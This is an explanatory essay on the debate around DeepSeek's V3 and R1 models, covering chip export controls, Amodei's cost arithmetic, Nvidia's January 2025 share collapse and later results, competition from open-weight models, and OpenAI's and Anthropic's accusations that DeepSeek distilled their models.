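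The hardware work partly supports this story, since DeepSeek put great effort into working around the H800's weak point. However, the slowest connections in its cluster were between machines, and Nvidia had not slowed those to satisfy the export rules. An American company training the same model on H100s would have needed many of the same tricks. Cheaper training is also useful with or without export controls. Amodei argued that the controls were not the main reason for DeepSeek's innovations and credited its engineers' talent.

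Others thought it was too early to judge the controls. DeepSeek trained V3 on a chip that was legal to export until October 2023, so the model showed what a Chinese company could do with hardware from before the stricter rules. RAND's *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025) called for making the controls smarter instead of abandoning them. The best quotation for this side came from DeepSeek's chief executive, who said in 2024 that money had never been the company's problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem".

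DeepSeek may also have had better chips than it admitted. Patel and colleagues estimated that its 50,000 chips included about 10,000 H100s, which were never legal to sell to China. A commenter in the selloff thread thought this made no sense, because a team with H100s would not have spent so much time working around the H800's limits. That is decent evidence that DeepSeek trained V3 on H800s, but not much evidence about what else the company owned. DeepSeek's own account can't settle the question either because, as Allen noted, admitting to having H100s would have meant confessing to breaking American law.

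### Amodei's essay and the replies

Amodei published his essay on 29 January to argue that DeepSeek's success made export controls more important, and much of it was about cost. He wrote that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had cost "a few $10M's" to train, not billions. He guessed that the cost of reaching a given level of performance fell about fourfold a year. Anthropic had trained Sonnet 9 to 12 months earlier, so an equally good model should now be three to four times cheaper to train. V3 was somewhat worse than Sonnet, which he counted as another factor of two. A model like V3 could therefore cost about an eighth as much as Sonnet and still be "on trend".

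In the Hacker News thread on the essay, Palmik worked through the arithmetic and kalkin corrected it. The result depends heavily on two numbers that readers couldn't check, Sonnet's cost and the fourfold annual rate. V3 would be on the trend if Sonnet had cost about $45 million, eight times V3's reported cost. If Sonnet cost $30 million, V3 was only about five times cheaper and slightly behind the trend, while at $60 million V3 was nearly 11 times cheaper and ahead of it. V3 would also be well ahead at the rate of 1.68-fold a year that Amodei's team, then at OpenAI, estimated in 2020 for better algorithms alone. Amodei had reasons for using a higher number, including better hardware and faster research, and Patel and colleagues also cited estimates of fourfold.

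Some replies were about Amodei's motives, and snake_doc pointed to the incentives behind the essay. Anthropic competes with DeepSeek, so it stands to gain if Chinese companies can't buy chips. This is a good reason to be careful with the unpublished cost of Sonnet, but it doesn't affect the argument that one training run is not a company's whole budget, which Epoch AI made independently. Amodei took the estimate of 50,000 chips from Patel and colleagues, so his use of it doesn't independently support their work.

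highfrequency defended the essay but worried about its arms-race language. Amodei had described two possible futures. In one, both the United States and China get the millions of chips needed for very powerful AI, and China might turn it into military dominance. In the other, only the United States and its allies have such systems, and they might take a lasting lead. He argued that smugglers could hide tens of thousands of chips but not millions, so DeepSeek's stock did not show that the controls were useless. He also wrote that he did not see DeepSeek's researchers as adversaries.

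### How little the threads discussed AI safety

Amodei based his argument on a forecast that AI "smarter than almost all humans at almost all things" would most likely arrive in 2026–2027. gadtfly complained that nobody in the thread was discussing the forecast.

The complaint fits the other threads too, where people worried about censorship, privacy and wasted investment, but seldom about AI causing serious harm or escaping human control. When someone in the selloff thread brought up AI that builds better AI, another commenter replied that talk of superintelligence was "a total distraction" from the value AI had already created. In the Stargate discussion, a commenter mentioned President Trump's repeal of President Biden's order on AI safety, mainly as an example of OpenAI's political influence. Another said they would rather somebody other than tech billionaires discovered human-level AI,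 which at least raised the question of who would control it.

On LessWrong, a forum where AI risk is a central subject, readers of the same essay focused on its forecast. In the comments on *Dario Amodei on DeepSeek and Export Controls*, one reader objected that China and several other countries could steal the first such models almost immediately, so a lead in training might not last. The reader conceded that those countries might still lack the chips to run the models on a large scale. A week later, Schneider (2025) interviewed Amodei in *ChinaTalk* about a more direct safety concern, that DeepSeek would generate information on bioweapons.

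### Chip supply after January 2025

Amodei had wanted the United States to ban the H20, the weaker chip that Nvidia could still sell to China. In April 2025 the government began requiring a licence for it, which halted sales, but in July it agreed to let sales resume. In December President Trump said Nvidia could sell the much stronger H200 to approved Chinese customers. Anyone judging the controls by China's later progress has to account for these changes.

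The revised R1 paper added that DeepSeek had used A100s, an older Nvidia chip, for early experiments on a smaller model before training R1 on H800s. According to Patel and colleagues, High-Flyer had bought 10,000 A100s in 2021, before any restrictions. The Decoder's *Deepseek says training its R1 model cost just $294,000* reported that Nvidia had confirmed the H800s also arrived before the rules changed. Both statements concern the chips used for R1 and don't account for the H100s that Patel and colleagues believed DeepSeek had.

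## Reading the market and rivals' claims: Nvidia, open weights and distillation

On Monday 27 January 2025, Nvidia's shares opened about 12.5% down and closed about 17% down. The company lost $589 billion in market value, the most any company had lost in one day. The timing is odd, because DeepSeek had published V3's training cost a month earlier and released R1 a week earlier. According to MarketWatch's *I was wondering how the big Nvidia short happened*, Nvidia's shares rose over the week of R1's release.

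Over the weekend, many people in technology read an essay on why Nvidia's shares were too expensive.

### Emanuel's case against Nvidia's shares

Jeffrey Emanuel, a former hedge fund analyst who had moved into software, posted *The Short Case for Nvidia Stock* early on Saturday. Shorting a stock means betting that its price will fall, though Emanuel told MarketWatch that he had no such bet on Nvidia. The number of people reading the essay at one time rose from 35 that morning to 1,500 that night. A partner at Y Combinator, which owns Hacker News, was among those who shared it. Hacker News users discussed it under a milder title, *The impact of competition and DeepSeek on Nvidia*.

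Emanuel thought investors were paying for near-perfect results from Nvidia, at about 20 times its expected 2025 sales. He asked what would happen to the stock if annual growth came in at 85% instead of over 100%, or if gross margin, the share of revenue left after the cost of making its products, slipped from about 75% to 70%. He did not predict that Nvidia would lose its lead.

In his account, Nvidia's moat was its reliable Linux drivers, the CUDA programming system, fast connections between chips, and the profits it could put back into research. He saw threats to all four. Newer programming tools let developers write code once and run it on several companies' chips. Cerebras was making a chip with about 57 times the area of an H100, which reduced the need to connect many small ones. Nvidia's biggest customers were designing their own chips, and Amazon was preparing a cluster of more than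 400,000 of its own for Anthropic.

DeepSeek was only the last part of Emanuel's argument, and his numbers there were the weakest. He accepted an estimate that DeepSeek had trained its models about 45 times more efficiently than its rivals, and suggested dividing the industry's demand for computing by perhaps 25 or 30. But measured in GPU hours, V3's training was about 11 times more efficient than that of Meta's largest Llama model.

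Hacker News readers also corrected Emanuel's claim that V3 needed to keep only its 37 billion active parameters in memory and so could fit on two consumer graphics cards. One pointed out that V3 chooses experts separately at each layer, and another added that the next token might need different ones, so the whole model has to stay loaded. The mistake made V3 look much easier to run than it was, which exaggerated the threat to Nvidia.

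The main objection in the *The impact of competition and DeepSeek on Nvidia* thread was that no single competitor threatened all of Nvidia's advantages. One company had better interconnects and another was working on drivers, but customers wanted everything to work together. Someone replied that this missed the point of the essay, which was about Nvidia's share price. They argued that slightly slower growth and some pressure on margins could take 25% off the stock while Nvidia remained the market leader.

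It is hard to tell how much the essay contributed to the selloff. Emanuel noticed that San Jose, near Nvidia's headquarters, had more simultaneous readers than any other city, and guessed that Nvidia employees had sold their shares. But his website could show only where the readers were. DeepSeek's app had also reached the top of the App Store by that Monday, which gave investors another reason to notice the company. In a later Hacker News discussion, HarHarVeryFunny credited the essay with setting off the press coverage, while MostlyStable thought the app had amazed people who had not tried a chatbot since the original ChatGPT.

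Professional analysts hardly changed their minds. On 31 January, 61 of the 67 analysts MarketWatch counted still rated Nvidia a buy, and none rated it a sell. Axios' *The new AI trade emerging after DeepSeek shock* (2025) said Nvidia's value, still more than $3 trillion that Thursday, was "not what a burst bubble looks like".

### Would cheaper AI mean fewer chips?

In the selloff thread, one commenter called the crash "absolutely rational." They argued that if a small company could nearly match OpenAI's best model, OpenAI had no moat, and investors would no longer give it the billions of dollars that had been paying for Nvidia's chips. On this view, Nvidia could lose sales even if AI itself became more popular.

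Another commenter thought DeepSeek had shown that there were large savings still to find, so companies would stop ordering chips while their engineers looked for them. This commenter considered OpenAI's moat irrelevant. Someone answered that a lab able to train ten times more efficiently would train a model ten times larger. The reply was that a larger model might be only slightly better and too unwieldy to run.

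One commenter made a similar argument by comparing AI with internet video. In the late 1980s and early 1990s, the commenter recalled, network engineers assumed that television-quality video would need about 50 times the bandwidth of a standard Netflix stream today. They planned expensive networks to carry it, but better compression made much of that capacity unnecessary. The commenter suggested that DeepSeek's algorithms might likewise make many of Nvidia's chips unnecessary.

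The first objection was that compression had helped the companies selling bandwidth, because it made video cheap enough for everyone to watch and internet providers earned far more as a result. Another commenter agreed that the industry had gained, but pointed out that Cisco, its most fashionable equipment supplier, was still trading below its 2000 peak. Cisco did not pass that peak until December 2025. Someone else noted that Cisco had been worth $3 a share in 1994 and $13 after the crash, so the comparison depended on whether Nvidia's position was closer to Cisco's in 1994 or in 2001.

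People on Nvidia's side often cited the Jevons paradox, named after the economist William Stanley Jevons, who observed in 1865 that more efficient steam engines had increased Britain's consumption of coal. A commenter in the selloff thread explained when it applies:

$$\text{change in chips needed} = \frac{\text{change in AI use}}{\text{change in efficiency}}$$

If each chip can do ten times as much and people use five times as much AI, the world needs half as many chips. Demand for chips rises only if AI use grows more than tenfold. Another commenter wrote that the paradox "isn't some iron law like gravity".

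Even a growing market might have disappointed investors. One commenter supposed that the AI market grew tenfold while the chips needed for each task fell by half, so that chip demand grew fivefold. If Nvidia's price assumed 40% growth a year for ten years, investors were expecting

$$1.4^{10} \approx 29$$

times as much. The commenter went on to say that work was moving from Nvidia's chips to ordinary processors, which several people corrected. The arithmetic doesn't depend on that error, though the 40% was an assumption about what investors believed.

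The Jevons argument is also about how many chips Nvidia sells, while shareholders care about profit. One commenter observed that selling 100 chips at a profit of $1 each is worse than selling 20 at $10. At a 90% margin, a chip's price is ten times its production cost, and at a 50% margin it is only twice that cost. If competition cut Nvidia's margin from 90% to 50%, the company would have to sell many more chips to earn the same profit.

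Another commenter defended Nvidia by arguing that DeepSeek's main saving was in training, while most computing goes into serving users. Companies train a model once, but they may then run it for a hundred million people every day. Someone replied that DeepSeek's compressed memory had made serving cheaper too, but the original commenter considered this ordinary progress compared with the saving in training. Nvidia publicly made much the same argument, saying that running models "requires significant numbers of Nvidia GPUs and high-performance networking". Reasoning models strengthened the argument because their long chains of thought take extra computing.

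Greater use of AI models would not necessarily help Nvidia, however. Training a large model takes thousands of closely connected chips, which are Nvidia's speciality, but running one takes far fewer. Several commenters expected companies such as AMD, Cerebras and Google to take more of the work of running models.

### The dilemma about Nvidia's moat

One commenter argued that Nvidia was overvalued whatever happened to AI. If AI wasn't worth trillions of dollars, neither was the company selling chips for it. If AI was worth trillions, competitors would spend a small fraction of that to recreate CUDA and take part of the market.

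The replies focused on the second half. They argued that a new programming system needs developers as well as software, and that developers stay where the tools and other developers are. One commenter cited Windows Phone. Microsoft had paid the commenter's employer to port its app, and the employer did so, but the phone failed anyway.

The original commenter pointed out in reply that people expect their one phone to run everything, so a phone with a tenth of the apps is nearly useless. But a research group can switch all its chips at once if its code is among the 10% that a rival chip supports, and a cloud company can switch some of its chips. Rivals could start with the most popular AI models and add the rest later.

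Another participant asked how long this would take and what market share Nvidia would have afterwards. The dilemma's main weakness as a case for selling is that it includes no estimate of either. If competitors needed ten years, Nvidia could earn enough in the meantime to justify its price.

### What happened to Nvidia

So far, the optimists have been right about Nvidia's sales. In the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026, Nvidia's revenue was $115.8 billion, up 103% in a year, with $107.6 billion coming from data centres. Its gross margin was 74.8%, almost the same as when Emanuel wrote. Another commenter in January 2025 had expected Nvidia to keep its margins as Apple had in smartphones, while one had declared Nvidia to be worth "20-30 billion or so in reality", which is less than its net income of $65.3 billion in the October 2026 quarter.

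Growth did slow for a while, as Emanuel had feared. Revenue grew 62% in the same quarter of 2025, well below the 85% he had asked about, but the shares kept rising. Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia on Verge of Becoming First Company With $6 Trillion Market Value* (2026) reported a record share price that October. The company had been worth about $3.5 trillion before the selloff. The article also described Nvidia's valuation as near its lowest in years, which means profits had grown faster than the share price. Emanuel had a point that investors would not always pay so much for each dollar of profit, but profits rose enough to more than offset the lower valuation.

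Nvidia's margin may be starting to fall. The company forecast a margin of 71–72% on revenue of $130 billion for the following quarter, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). The revenue forecast assumed no sales of data centre chips to China.

The shares have also remained volatile. Nvidia lost about $800 billion in market value in the week its chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Shares Tumble 13% After CEO Jensen Huang Resigns* (2026). On 23 November it gained more than $1.1 trillion, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Nvidia adds $1.1 trillion in a single session, a stock market first* (2026), nearly twice what it lost on the day of the DeepSeek selloff.

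In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026), Epoch AI estimated that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score with AI was falling about 13-fold a year. The cost of scoring 75% on a test of PhD-level science fell from about 30 cents a question in January 2025 to 0.04 cents in under 18 months. Nvidia's sales grew despite this 750-fold fall, which was far larger than the saving that had alarmed investors.

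This growth fits the Jevons argument, but lower prices may not have caused all of it, because the models also improved and people had more reasons to use them. The long decline in prices supports MostlyStable's argument that it had already been normal for a couple of years to see similar performance at a much lower cost six to nine months later.

### Free models and the closed labs

Commenters expected R1 to be worse news for OpenAI and Anthropic than for Nvidia. Any company could offer R1 as a service, so competition would push its price towards the cost of running it. Willison noted that OpenAI charged 27 times as much for o1 as DeepSeek did for R1. A closed lab could then charge more only if its model was better, and DeepSeek had publicly explained how to catch up. One person asked whether DeepSeek was really "publishing all their secret sauce".

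In the Nvidia thread, one commenter had already moved entirely to DeepSeek and said switching costs were zero. Unlike a social network, a chatbot doesn't become less useful when your friends use a different one. Others replied that ChatGPT was the only chatbot most people had heard of, and that subscribers are lazy. One compared OpenAI with Spotify, which keeps many of its customers because cancelling is a bother.

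To explain why DeepSeek would give away something so valuable, commenters quoted an earlier interview with its founder, Liang Wenfeng. He thought closed source could provide only a temporary moat against a disruptive technology, and that DeepSeek's real advantage was its team and what they learned together. He argued that the company lost nothing by publishing and that engineers found it rewarding when others built on their work. He called open source "more of a cultural behavior than a commercial one". He also wanted China to contribute to new technology after decades of relying on other countries' inventions.

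These reasons are partly commercial, despite Liang's description, because a company whose advantage over rivals is its staff benefits from whatever attracts good staff. Some commenters were more suspicious and saw an attempt to destroy the value of American companies. Another replied by asking whether Linux had been a Finnish plot against commercial Unix. Someone else thought that even if DeepSeek wanted to weaken rich companies by giving everyone a good model, the world would still be better off.

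The most serious accusation was dumping, selling below cost until competitors give up and then raising prices. One commenter said cheap, nearly identical Chinese air filters had replaced a trusted brand on Amazon, and suspected that the state subsidized both the filters and DeepSeek. Others replied that American start-ups had long used investors' money in the same way.

Dumping is a poor description of releasing an open model, because DeepSeek can't raise the price of weights that other companies already have, and its licence lets them keep using and selling R1. It could keep a later model closed, but competitors would still have R1 and the published methods. Nobody in the exchange produced evidence of a subsidy. In the Nvidia thread, another commenter wondered whether the Chinese government had timed the release to follow President Trump's announcement of American AI plans. If the commenter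 meant Stargate, R1 came out a day before that announcement.

The prediction that closed labs would struggle to raise money has failed. Anthropic sold about $81 billion of shares in November 2026 and ended its first day of trading worth roughly $1.75 trillion, the Associated Press reported in *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever*. A commenter in the selloff thread had written that DeepSeek was bad only for the idea that OpenAI or Anthropic would become profitable and worth "orders of magnitude" more than Apple. Apple was already worth over $3 trillion then, so Anthropic's valuation fell far short of that, but investors still valued the company highly despite competition from free models.

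Commenters were right, though, that American companies would adopt Chinese models. The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (November 2026) described a report by the Republican chairs of two House committees, who named Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor as examples. According to the report, companies used the models because they were cheap, worked well and were easy to customise. The chairs wanted to keep such models out of federal contract work, so they had a reason to stress how far the practice had spread, and three examples don't show how common it is. Even so, cheap open models didn't stop closed labs from being extremely valuable.

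Free models can also be good for Nvidia, because somebody has to buy chips to run them. By November 2026 Nvidia had agreed to acquire Hugging Face, a platform for sharing open models.

### OpenAI's accusation of distillation

Two days after the selloff, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had evidence of DeepSeek using its models' outputs to train a competitor, which OpenAI's terms forbade. OpenAI did not publish the evidence. Many Hacker News users were delighted by the irony of OpenAI complaining that someone had taken its data.

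The commenter Imnimo thought it silly to accuse DeepSeek of unfairly training on OpenAI's text, because OpenAI had built its own models by scraping other people's writing from the internet. But Imnimo thought another accusation was plausible, that DeepSeek had not really matched o1 from scratch. DeepSeek's own distilled models showed how much a model could gain from a stronger one's answers. If R1 had gained in the same way, its low cost would be weaker evidence that a company could reach the frontier cheaply on its own.

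Two facts known at the time counted against direct copying of o1. OpenAI hid o1's full chain of thought, so DeepSeek could not have collected it through the ordinary service. R1-Zero had also learned to reason without worked examples. Neither fact ruled out that V3's base model had been trained on OpenAI's outputs.

DeepSeek answered in September 2025, in the correspondence with reviewers that *Nature* published alongside the R1 paper. It said it had not trained R1 on reasoning examples generated by OpenAI's models, but acknowledged that some of the web pages it used to train V3's base model contained answers written by those models. Lewis Tunstall of Hugging Face, one of the reviewers, told *Nature*'s reporters that he couldn't be completely sure R1 hadn't been trained on OpenAI's examples. But he thought other labs' attempts to reproduce the work suggested that the method didn't need OpenAI's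 data.

Imnimo's second accusation was therefore right in a limited sense. DeepSeek started with a model that had probably learned from some of OpenAI's text, as nearly any model trained on the recent web would have. But R1-Zero made its large gains in mathematics later, during reinforcement learning. OpenAI's text may have improved the starting model, but it doesn't explain those gains by itself.

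American labs made broader accusations in 2026. In February, OpenAI told a House committee that DeepSeek was still trying to distil American models. The same month, in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed over 150,000 of these to DeepSeek. DeepSeek had used about 800,000 examples to train its distilled R1 models, so 150,000 could be a useful addition to a training set. These accusations concern later conduct and don't establish how DeepSeek made R1.
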